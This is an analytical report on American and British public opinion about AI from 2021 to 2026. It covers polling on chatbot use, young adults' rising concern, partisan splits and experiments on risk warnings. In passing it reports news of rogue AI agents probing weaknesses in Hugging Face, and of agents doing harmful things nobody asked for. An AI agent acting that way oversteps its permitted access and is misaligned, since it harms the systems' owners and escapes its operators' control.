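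It can be reasonable to become calmer about AI after using it. Someone who had pictured ChatGPT as a scheming robot, and then found a text box that got some facts wrong, had good reason to be less afraid of the 2023 version. People who find that a chatbot saves them time can also reasonably take a better view of AI's overall effect, which includes its benefits, without changing their minds about any of the risks.

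People who use AI can judge better than non-users how often a chatbot is wrong about subjects they know, whether it saves them time, and what it still can't do. But they don't know any better where their data goes, what other companies are planning, or how a future system will behave. Annenberg's heavy users seem to have recognised some of these limits, since using AI daily hasn't made them more likely than non-users to trust it with jobs or privacy.

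None of the experiments described here checked whether people's beliefs about AI's risks became more accurate. Some evidence suggests that the public is learning what AI can do. Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people at driving fell by seven points. The share fell by six points for financial advice and five for medical advice. In Tully and colleagues' study, high scorers also thought AI was more capable than low scorers did. Their view is probably more accurate, given how far LEAP's public participants underestimated AI's progress. But Americans were about as likely in 2026 as in 2023 to think that AI did more harm than good.

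On present evidence, using a chatbot makes people feel better about AI, at least while they are taking a survey, and probably teaches them something about what it can do. It gives them little basis for judging the risk of mass unemployment or catastrophe. Testing whether it improves their judgment about anything else would require a longer experiment. Researchers could give a random half of a large group free access to a chatbot for six months, then ask everyone for probabilities on questions that will soon have answers, such as how many frauds the police will attribute to AI next year or whether their own employer will cut staff.

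## Why has concern risen most among young adults?

In 2021, Americans under 30 were less worried about AI than any other age group. By 2026 most of them were more concerned than excited, although they use chatbots more than older people do. The table shows the share of each age group who told Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change, 2021–23 | Change, 2023–26 |
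|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% | +11 | +13 |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% | +14 | +3 |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% | +18 | −12 |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% | +18 | −2 |

Over the five years, concern rose by 24 points among the under-30s, more than in any other group. But in the first two years it rose least among them. Their views changed differently from everyone else's only after 2023, so that is the period that needs explaining.

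Gallup's series with Bentley University also shows young adults becoming more negative about AI between 2023 and 2025 while older adults became less so. The share of 18-to-29-year-olds who said AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Among all adults, the share fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025. If under-30s are about a fifth of adults, the share among everyone else must have fallen from about 42% to 30% over those two years, then risen to 37% in 2026.

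Young adults' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell. In 2025, 30% trusted them at least somewhat, about the same as other adults. A year later, 20% did, and the share with no trust at all had risen from 29% to 41%.

Figures for one age group are less precise than those for the whole population. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) gives margins of error of 2.6 to 2.8 points for men, women and supporters of each party, but none for age groups. If under-30s were a fifth of the sample, their margin would be about √5 times the full sample's 1.8 points, or 4 points. If they were a tenth, it would be nearly 6. The margin for a change between two years would then be 6 to 8 points. The 13-point rise since 2023 is too large to be chance, but the 8-point rise in the last year is borderline, and the 4-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups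 in 2026 could easily be noise.

### Age, period and cohort

Researchers distinguish three reasons why attitudes might differ between age groups or change over time. An age effect comes from getting older or reaching a new stage of life, such as looking for a first job. A period effect comes from events that everyone lives through at once, such as the release of ChatGPT. A cohort effect comes from when people were born and stays with them as they age.

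Repeated surveys can't fully separate the three, because anyone's birth year is the survey year minus their age. Suppose that concern changes by a points for each year of age, p points for each calendar year and c points for each later year of birth:

Concern = a × age + p × year + c × (year − age)

= (a − c) × age + (p + c) × year

The surveys can't separate the effects of age (a), survey year (p) and year of birth (c). They reveal only a − c, the difference in concern per year of age within one survey, and p + c, the change per calendar year among people of the same age. In 2021, for example, concern rose by roughly a quarter of a point with each year of age. People may become more worried as they get older, or earlier generations may always have been warier of computers, and both would produce the same numbers. Interviewing the same people every year doesn't solve the problem, because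 they all get a year older between interviews, so any change could come from their age or from the events of that year.

The formula hides only steady trends, however. Sudden changes, and changes in one age group alone, can still rule out some explanations.

Ageing alone can't explain why concern has risen among young adults since 2021, because Pew's youngest group is always aged 18 to 29. The idea that people grow more worried as they age does fit the 2021 figures, in which concern was higher in each older group. A period effect, meaning a change over time that affects everyone, would fit the first two years fairly well if it were the same size for all ages. It doesn't fit the changes after 2023, when concern rose by 13 points in one group and fell by 12 in another.

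A cohort effect could work only by replacement, as people turn 30 and new 18-year-olds take their place. Between 2023 and 2026 about a quarter of the group changed in this way. If the other three-quarters had stayed at 42%, the share x of the newcomers who were concerned would have to satisfy

0.75 × 42% + 0.25 × x = 55%

which gives x = 94%. This assumes that concern was even across the group in 2023, but no plausible correction would bring 94% down to a believable figure. Many of the same young people must have changed their minds.

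That leaves something that happened after 2023 and affected young adults more than others. The table can't show whether this was because of their stage of life or their generation.

### Looking for a first job

The most popular explanation is the job market. In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggests that worsening prospects for entry-level workers may be making young people angry.

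The timing is consistent with worry about jobs driving the rise in concern. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%. In Gallup's surveys, that share rose from 62% to 75% in one year, while the share who saw more harm than good in AI rose by 11 points.

But young people are no gloomier about jobs in general than older workers are. In Pew's data, they have only caught up with 30-to-64-year-olds. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), a May 2026 poll, found that they were still somewhat less likely to expect job losses. Expecting job losses is also evidently not enough to make people more worried about AI. Gallup found that the share of 45-to-59-year-olds expecting fewer jobs rose by nine points to 84%, while Pew found that 50-to-64-year-olds became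 less concerned about AI overall.

Young people may have more to lose because most of their working lives are ahead of them. GovTech's *Are young people confident that AI will improve their job prospects?* describes a Harvard poll from autumn 2025 in which 59% of 18-to-29-year-olds saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48% for outsourcing and 31% for immigration. But only 26% called AI a major threat.

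Teenagers are a useful comparison because most have not yet looked for a career. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. It found that 36% expected AI to affect them personally in a positive way over the next twenty years, while 15% expected a negative effect. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse balance among adults under 30 in February 2026, with 20% expecting a positive effect and 37% a negative one.

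If the job market were the cause, we would expect a swing that large around the age of 18. We could also see one if people born after about 2008 were a more hopeful generation, or if living with parents made the future look less daunting. Some of the swing could also come from differences between the surveys, because the teenagers came from a different panel and answered about five months earlier. If they turn against AI when they start applying for jobs, the generational explanation will look much weaker.

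British students fit this account less well, because they show that people can see AI as a threat to their careers and still approve of it. In King's College London's April 2026 survey, 60% of students expected AI to have made the job market much tougher by the time they graduate, and 34% expected job losses fast enough to cause civil unrest, compared with 22% of the public. But 43% of students thought AI was positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the public.

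### School, creativity and relationships

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), conducted for the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures, surveyed more than 1,500 members of Generation Z (ages 14 to 29). Eight in ten thought AI tools would probably make learning harder for them in the future, and 42% thought AI would hurt their ability to think carefully, a larger share than thought it would help.

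These worries are common, but they do not explain the recent rise well. Concern about critical thinking had not changed significantly since 2025. Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 56% of school pupils use AI at least weekly, compared with 48% of Gen Z adults, but that pupils in the same survey were less likely to expect it to harm learning (74% against 83%). If AI in the classroom were driving the trend, pupils should be the more worried group.

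Only 26% of teenagers in McClain and colleagues' survey expected AI to have a bad effect on society. Of those, more wrote about overreliance or the loss of critical thinking and creativity (34%) than about jobs (25%).

The evidence on creativity is stronger. Gottfried and colleagues found that 20% of under-30s thought chatbots hurt their creativity, while 25% thought they helped. Among chatbot users, the share reporting harm was about 30% for under-30s, 23% for ages 30 to 49, 17% for ages 50 to 64 and 9% for over-65s. Pew doesn't appear to have asked this in earlier years, so it's unclear whether this view has become more common as concern has risen.

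Personal experience of damaged relationships is a less likely cause. Only 7% of all adults told Pew Research Center that chatbots hurt their relationships, and the answers differed little by age. Young people do tend to expect AI to make human connection harder to find in society generally.

### Heavier use

Changes in AI use and concern since 2024 don't support the idea that young adults are more worried because they use AI more and so see more of its faults.

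| Age | Change in share using chatbots, 2024–26 | Change in share mainly concerned, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +11 | +16 |
| 30–49 | +20 | +4 |
| 50–64 | +17 | −9 |
| 65 and over | +11 | 0 |

Chatbot use grew most among people in their thirties and forties, who are now about as likely as the under-30s to use chatbots daily. Their concern barely changed. Pew changed its question about use, but that is unlikely to have altered which age group's use grew most.

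Gen Z's use of AI hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, but their feelings about it worsened. Daily users were also much less likely than non-users to say that AI made them angry (18% against 59%) or anxious (28% against 60%). Part of that gap exists because people who dislike AI avoid using it, but if using AI raised concern, daily users should be the more negative group. Even so, the share of daily users who were excited about AI fell by 18 percentage points from a year earlier.

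### Less excited, more angry

The Gen Z studies also suggest that young people may become "more concerned than excited" without becoming more anxious. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who said AI made them excited fell from 36% to 22%, and the share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%. Anger rose from 22% to 31%, but anxiety barely changed, from 41% in the first study (Gallup, 2025) to 42% in the second.

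Over that year, young people became less excited and angrier, but not more anxious. Someone can move into Pew's "more concerned than excited" group just by becoming less excited, and the share of under-30s who were mainly excited fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026. Some of the rise in concern that Pew measured is therefore probably disappointment. People are also usually angry at someone or something, which would fit the sharp fall in young people's trust in businesses that use AI.

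Young adults are gloomy about much besides AI. In autumn 2021, 39% of young Americans expected to be better off than their parents and 17% expected to be worse off. By autumn 2026, 25% expected to be better off and 27% worse off (Peck and Talev, 2026, *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump*). In the 2026 poll, 64% called AI replacing jobs a serious threat to their long-term financial security, but 79% said the same of rising prices and 68% of trade wars (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds*).

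AI may therefore be just one of many things that worry young people. The spring edition of the poll, Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026), asked them to name the national issue that concerned them most, and too few named AI for it to get its own category. General pessimism probably accounts for part of the trend. To find out how much, a pollster would have to check whether the young people who became gloomier about their finances were the same ones who turned against AI.

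### Is it the same outside the United States?

No survey discussed here shows a similar rise among young people outside the United States. In Pew's 25-country survey of spring 2025, younger people were generally less worried than older ones. But in June 2025 Americans under 30 were also less worried than the over-65s, by nine points, so the gap could since have narrowed in other countries too without anyone recording it.

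King's College London's new British tracker includes a separate sample of 1,002 people aged 16 to 29. Explanations specific to the United States, such as its politics or technology companies, remain possible until the tracker's later waves appear.

### Are the young better calibrated now?

Young Americans now give much the same answers as people over 65, which doesn't show that either group is right.

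The American evidence that AI harms employment is concentrated among workers in their early twenties, and it grew stronger between 2025 and 2026. A 23-year-old therefore had more reason than a 55-year-old to become more worried. It is less certain that young people were responding to that evidence. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) attributes some of their pessimism to alarming headlines and notes that remote work and employers' reluctance to train beginners may also be holding down hiring.

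Young people are not clearly better informed about AI and jobs than the public as a whole. King's College London found that young people's median guess for the share of British workers whose jobs AI could affect was 40%, slightly closer to the International Monetary Fund's estimate of 70% than the public's 35%. But students were twice as likely as the public to believe, wrongly, that entry-level vacancies had risen since 2022 (19% against 9%). They were also nearly twice as likely to name AI as the main reason for the fall in vacancies, though economists still dispute whether it is.

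One apparent error may be smaller than it looks. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 said that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, and Axios comments that the actual share of job losses is smaller. The two shares measure different things, since one layoff can be known to dozens of people. Goldman Sachs' count of layoffs that companies blamed on AI comes to about one in 820 workers. If those layoffs were spread at random, someone who knows n workers would know at least one victim with probability

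1 − (819/820)^n

which reaches 27% when n is about 260. Few people know why 260 acquaintances left their jobs, so some of the 27% are probably mistaken or counting layoffs that no company announced. With 50 acquaintances the figure would be 6%. The belief looks exaggerated, but by much less than a comparison with the layoff rate suggests.

Older people may be less overconfident about predicting AI's effects. Gottfried and colleagues found that 21% of over-65s weren't sure how AI would affect society over twenty years, compared with 8% of under-30s. Such doubt is sensible, although many older people may be unsure only because they have heard little about AI. Leaving out people who gave no opinion also narrows the gap between generations. Among all respondents, 37% of under-30s and 28% of over-65s expected AI to harm them personally, but among those who gave an opinion, the figures were about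 42% and 39%.

Researchers could get better evidence by comparing Brier scores by age on questions that resolve within a year or two, such as whether unemployment among new graduates will rise. LEAP could do this with its public forecasts. Researchers could also compare concern among young people in different occupations. If concern has risen much more among trainee programmers than among trainee nurses, young people are probably responding to the risk to their own jobs. If it has risen equally, headlines or general gloom would be the better explanation.

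## Do news events change concern, and does the change last?

News about AI can make people more worried, but the effect doesn't always last. During the warnings of 2023, concern rose sharply in Britain and the United States. Americans' general unease has stayed high since then, but the share who feared AI would end the human race fell by ten percentage points in twenty months. Another round of warnings in September 2026 had little visible effect in the clearest before-and-after comparison. By then, Democrats had become more worried than Republicans, which was a larger change.

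### How to measure an event's effect

A poll taken the week after an alarming story can show how worried people are, but not whether the story worried them, unless a pollster asked a similar sample the same question before the story broke. Our World in Data points out that most surveys about AI are snapshots, and that long series with comparable questions are rare.

Even with an earlier reading, something else may have changed in the meantime. People might have become gloomier about everything because of a war or a recession. A control question, about a danger that the story shouldn't affect, helps to remove such influences:

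Effect = (change in concern about AI) − (change in concern about the control)

Suppose concern about AI rises from 30% to 42% while concern about asteroids rises from 20% to 25%. The estimated effect of the AI story is 12 − 5 = 7 percentage points. Asking again some months later shows how much of the effect is left.

A panel study would be better still. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) could run one by interviewing the same people again, since it finished a round of interviews on 19 July 2026, two months before the September warnings.

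### Vivid stories and the people who repeat them

News may change concern through the availability heuristic, which is people's tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come to mind easily. A story about an AI agent breaking into a company's computers is easy to picture, so people who have just read it may think such break-ins are more likely than they did the day before. If this were the only cause, the effect would shrink as people forgot the story, just as purchases of earthquake insurance rise after an earthquake and fall as memories fade.

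Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues offered a broader explanation in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). They compared news of a hazard to a signal that passes through stations such as scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends. Each station can strengthen the signal by repeating, dramatising or arguing about it, or by giving it a symbolic meaning, and each can also weaken it. The public's reaction then has further effects, such as new laws or lost trust in an industry, which make more news. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it badly damaged the American nuclear industry. Smoking, by contrast, is a familiar hazard that long caused less alarm than its death toll warranted.

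If worry depends only on a vivid memory, it should fade for everyone who saw the story. If institutions sustain it, it can last for years and can differ between groups who get their news from different people, such as supporters of rival parties. Under either explanation, the worry could still be justified, since an accident can reveal a danger that nobody knew about.

### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

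Pew's measure of concern had barely changed two weeks after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, but it rose 14 points over the next eight months.

During those months, millions of people tried chatbots. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause in some AI development. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published its statement on the risk of extinction. Whichever of these raised concern, the effect has lasted. Pew Research Center found the same share mainly concerned in June 2026 as in August 2023.

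A British series measures the effect on fear of extinction more directly. Since 2016, YouGov (2023) has asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. "Robots/artificial intelligence" was picked by 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023, shortly after the extinction statement. No other cause rose between 2022 and 2023, which suggests that Britons hadn't simply become gloomier about everything. This comparison is imperfect because people could choose only three causes, so someone who added AI might have had to drop another, such as pandemics.

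A better control in the same survey is the share of Britons who thought an extinction event was likely in their own lifetime, which was around one in ten, no higher than the year before. If people had added AI to the dangers they already believed in, their estimate of the total danger should have risen, though a question like this might not detect a small rise. The warnings seem to have led people to count AI among the possible causes of extinction without making them think extinction was much more likely in their lifetime.

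The share of Britons who wanted the government to have realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 44% to 64% in a year, matching the share for volcanic eruptions and tsunamis. This increase is a reasonable response to a danger people had only just heard about.

Further coverage had less effect. In November 2023 the British government hosted an international AI Safety Summit, and newspapers again carried many warnings about human survival. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI concerned the survival of humanity, compared with 17% in May. Answers to the survey's other questions hadn't changed since May either. The people most open to the warnings may already have heard them by then.

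### Fear of extinction in the United States

YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

| Interviews | Concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
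| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |

The samples differ a good deal. YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 adults on 3 April. The survey a week later, which changed the question order and got the same total, sampled 1,000 adult citizens. The next survey, in YouGov (2023), sampled 1,989 adults. MarketingProfs, a marketing website, reports the late 2024 figure, which comes from 1,110 adults. YouGov (2025) gives both 2025 figures, and the June one comes from 1,112 citizens.

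YouGov puts the margin of error of the June 2025 survey at about 4 points. If the March survey was about as precise, the margin on the change between them is about 5.7 points, so the rise from 37% to 43% is only just too large to be due to chance. The fall from 46% to 36% is much less likely to be due to chance, because the change is bigger and the first survey had a very large sample.

YouGov's first survey in the series took place within two weeks after the pause letter, so nobody knows how much of the 46% was due to the letter. If the 36% of late 2024 was close to the normal level, the events of early 2023 had added about ten points, and that increase had disappeared by late 2024. It would be similar in size to the British rise, but the normal level is a guess because YouGov has no reading from before the letter.

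Support for the pause may have started to slip within days, from 69% in the first April survey to 61% when YouGov used the same wording a week later. The fall isn't clear evidence that the letter's effect was wearing off, because only about a third of the second survey's 1,000 respondents saw that wording, and they had just answered questions about nine ways the human race might end.

Workers' worry about their own jobs, a useful control for the longer series, hardly moved while fear of extinction fell and rose again. The share of American workers concerned that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI was 35% in July 2023, March 2024 and June 2025, and 34% in August 2024. In spring 2026, when the question also mentioned salary cuts, YouGov found 36%. Quinnipiac, which asked about jobs becoming obsolete, did find a rise in 2026. People can judge their own job partly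 from what happens at work, but everything they know about extinction by AI comes from other people, so it makes sense that the news affects fear of extinction more.

No single event in spring 2025 was as prominent as the pause letter, yet Americans became more negative about AI on several questions at once, so warnings alone don't easily explain the rise. The share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June, and was still 46% in spring 2026. Jones's daily survey, which used different respondents and a different question, also shows opinion turning against AI in spring 2025. A gradual change that lasts at least nine months looks more like amplification than the effect of remembering one vivid story.

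YouGov's more recent *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest figures. The share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If moderates are about midway between the two, the national figure would now be around 50%, the highest in the series.

### The warnings of September 2026

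In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development of advanced AI, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). News outlets were also reporting on rogue AI agents, including some from OpenAI that had probed for weaknesses in Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

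In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% thought the reverse. In late September, it found 53% and 34%. Even with perfectly random samples of about 1,400 people each time, chance alone could produce a change of nearly four points, so the warnings might have had a small effect in either direction, but they clearly didn't have a large one on this question.

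But Quinnipiac's question is about daily life, and the warnings were about catastrophe. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals could read about rogue agents, become frightened for her grandchildren and still expect AI to do her more good than harm this year. The comparison shows that the warnings didn't worsen people's view of everyday AI, but not whether they made people more afraid of losing control of AI.

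Opinions about the speed of development didn't become more negative either. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it too slow. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports figures of 64%, 27% and 8% from an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The pollsters recruit people differently, so the apparent fall of seven points may not be real. But if the warnings had caused a rise of several points, the polls should have shown it clearly.

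Judging by its title, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, found a rise in concern where Quinnipiac found none. The wording could explain the difference, because YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI are, which is much closer to what the warnings were about.

Concern was also rising in Britain, where YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the week of the warnings. But the rise had begun by the summer, when Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reported that UK adults increasingly thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Most of a British rise measured in September could therefore have happened before the warnings.

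### New questions can't show a change

The most quoted result of September was Quinnipiac's finding that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for comparison, so we can't tell from this poll whether concern rose in response to the warnings or had been at the same level for years.

Older polls suggest that concern may already have been high before the 2026 warnings. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports an August 2023 YouGov survey in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans among registered voters believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In a British YouGov poll one December, well before the 2026 warnings, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. Both questions differ from Quinnipiac's, so the results don't prove that nothing changed. They do show that about three-quarters of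 respondents can express belief or concern that AI *could* threaten humanity without a wave of warnings that month.

Striking headlines also appeared in quieter months. Android Central reported on an October 2025 poll under a headline saying that most Americans thought AI would eventually destroy humanity. In the same poll, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so some respondents must have given both answers. The two beliefs are consistent, since AI could be used as a weapon without being smarter than people, but some people were probably agreeing with whatever possibility they were shown.

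Pollsters also tend to ask new questions when a subject is in the news. If they had first asked about human survival in a quiet week in 2024, few newspapers would have reported the result. Readers therefore see the high figures just after alarming events and connect the two.

Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. In that poll, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. CBS News also found widespread worry that week about AI models harming people on their own. Neither result alone shows that worry had increased.

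A single poll can still give evidence of how confident people are. The 17% in the Politico poll sound surer than almost any expert whose estimate is public, including the OpenAI researcher who put the risk at 70%. Some of them may only have meant that a risk almost certainly exists, which is a natural reading of "could". But if even half meant that catastrophe is almost certain, about one American in twelve is far more confident than the evidence justifies.

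### Democrats and Republicans move apart

AI used to be one of the few subjects on which Democrats and Republicans agreed. They gave nearly identical answers in YouGov's 2023 poll and again in June 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. In 2026 their answers differed. The table compares seven polls. For Politico's poll, it uses people who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024 in place of Democrats and Republicans.

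| Poll | Belief | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2023 | AI could someday threaten human existence | 75% | 78% |
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 77% | 68% |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% | 60% |
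| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |

The growth in the gap between the parties is uncertain because most of the questions differ. "Very serious" is a stronger answer than "at least moderate", and the parties may differ more on stronger answers. YouGov's February and March question was about technology in general.

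The way a question is asked can make a party seem less worried than it is. In August 2025 YouGov gave Americans the list of extinction causes it uses in Britain and let them choose three. Among Democrats, 12% chose AI, compared with 18% of Republicans. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so Democrats had fewer choices left for AI.

The two questions about speed are the most alike. The Democratic figure barely changed between May and October, while the Republican figure was about 18 points lower in October. Differences in polling methods should have affected both parties' figures, unless the pollsters also define party supporters differently. So Republicans may well have become more relaxed about the pace of AI while its makers were asking to slow down.

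One possible reason is an elite cue, a signal from a prominent person that people use to form their own view. On 14 September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Few voters can check that claim, and many who trust Trump on other subjects will presumably trust him on this one. The same remark may make Democrats worry more.

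But Trump's remark can't have started the split, because the parties already differed by nine points in two polls earlier in the year. In YouGov's extinction series, liberals have become more worried since 2023, while conservatives have stayed about where they were. If Trump had mainly reassured his supporters, conservatives should have become less worried. Liberals could have been reacting to his support for the AI industry before September, or to something unrelated to him, such as the industry's effect on the environment, which Democrats care about more than Republicans do.

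Trump's cue also seems to have limited influence. In Politico's poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, and 44% wanted to pause development because AI is already "good enough", even though Trump had generally been dismissing such fears. The interviews ran from the day before his "hoax" remark to the day after, so they can't measure its full effect. In the October poll, 67% of all adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, too many to be only Democrats.

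Company leaders also give cues about AI risk, but people disagree about whether they are sincere. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity really believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. A sincere warning can still be wrong, but someone who thinks it is marketing has no reason to become more worried on hearing it. The same headline can therefore reasonably change how worried one reader is without affecting another.

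Trump's own tone on AI changed in the autumn. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they don't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed robust regulation (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). If Republicans take their view of AI from Trump, their concern should have risen somewhat by early 2027, even without new incidents. A rise wouldn't prove that Trump caused it, because he may have been following his voters, most of whom already saw a risk.

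### Worried voters with other priorities

Voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction seldom rank it as a top political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

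The title is unfair to voters. Someone who can pick only two issues may choose the cost of living and health care and still care a great deal about AI. When people in Public First's 15-country poll could pick more issues from a list, over a third included AI among their main concerns.

Jain's figures do imply something odder. If 27% think extinction is likely and 25% think so without making AI a top issue, only about 2% of voters do both. That leaves about 4% who rank AI highly without thinking extinction is likely. The share who make AI a top issue is therefore

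2/27 ≈ 7% of those who think extinction is likely

4/73 ≈ 5% of everyone else

Rounding could account for the whole difference. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make voters hardly more likely to treat it as a leading political issue. Either many people don't hold the belief they express to pollsters, or they see no way for their vote to affect the outcome. Most voters who put AI first are probably thinking of something other than extinction, such as jobs or a data centre planned near their home.

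### Evidence, coverage or party?

The public warnings of 2023 were evidence of risk for anyone who hadn't known that prominent AI scientists were worried, so the rise in concern was partly justified.

The fall in fear of extinction by late 2024 is harder to justify. AI kept improving, and twenty months without a catastrophe is very weak evidence that none is coming. Some people may have learned that other experts disagreed with the warnings, or found that chatbots made silly mistakes. But if many people just stopped thinking about the risk, they had no good reason to worry less.

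The amount of coverage doesn't fully explain the changes in concern either. The 2023 summit got a lot of coverage, but there was no measurable change in British attitudes, and Quinnipiac's figure didn't change after the September 2026 warnings. Concern rose in the spring of 2025 without a comparable increase in alarming news. None of these polls measured how much coverage people saw, so it could still have affected those who follow the news closely. In April 2023, for example, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never did. Frequent users had probably read more about the subject, but they were probably also younger, and young adults were twice as likely as pensioners to be concerned.

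Concern has risen overall since 2025, which is the direction the evidence would support. AI agents have done harmful things that nobody asked for, the evidence of harm to young workers has grown stronger, and the technology has advanced faster than forecasters expected. But conservatives had access to the same evidence, and their fear of extinction is about the same as in 2023.

People with different politics can reasonably respond differently to the same news if they trust different sources. A liberal who thinks the government won't control AI companies also has more reason to worry than a conservative who thinks it will. Those differences might explain part of a gap in concern, but they also existed in 2023, when the two sides were about equally worried. Party has since become a better predictor of how worried an American is. The risk of extinction is the same whichever party someone supports,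 so if liberals and conservatives now expect very different things from AI, at least one side has the probability wrong, and the polls can't show which.

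## Do warnings make concern more accurate or only stronger?

Warnings about AI make people more worried, at least for the next few minutes, but usually only slightly. It is far less clear that they make beliefs more accurate, because nearly every experiment has measured only whether concern rises. A rise makes concern more accurate only if people were worrying too little beforehand.

Experiments can isolate a warning's effect better than polls taken before and after a news event, because researchers in the best experiments randomly choose who reads the warning.

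### When more worry is better

Suppose a warning raises someone's estimate of a risk from a to b, and the true probability is q. The expected Brier score of any forecast f is

(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part is the same whatever the forecast, so only the distance between f and q matters. The warning has helped only if q is closer to b than to a:

q > (a + b)/2

If a warning raises a person's estimate of the risk from 2% to 10%, the new estimate is more accurate if the true figure is above 6%. If the true figure is 3%, the estimate was one point off before the warning and is seven points off after it. Similarly, reassurance that lowers an estimate makes it more accurate only if the true figure is below the midpoint between the old and new estimates.

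Nobody knows q for the largest AI risks, but we can detect some signs of a misleading message without knowing it. The message may make people worry more about harms for which it gave no evidence, or make them much surer than the evidence allows. A weak argument may also change their level of concern as much as a strong one.

### Extinction headlines and everyday harms

A common complaint about warnings, made in the *Nature* editorial that Price attacked, is that talk of doomsday distracts people from harms AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this complaint in the largest experiment on warnings. They ran three surveys between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people from the opt-in platform Prolific. All were American except 1,500 Britons in the second survey.

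Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's answers compared with the control group.

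| What people judged | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
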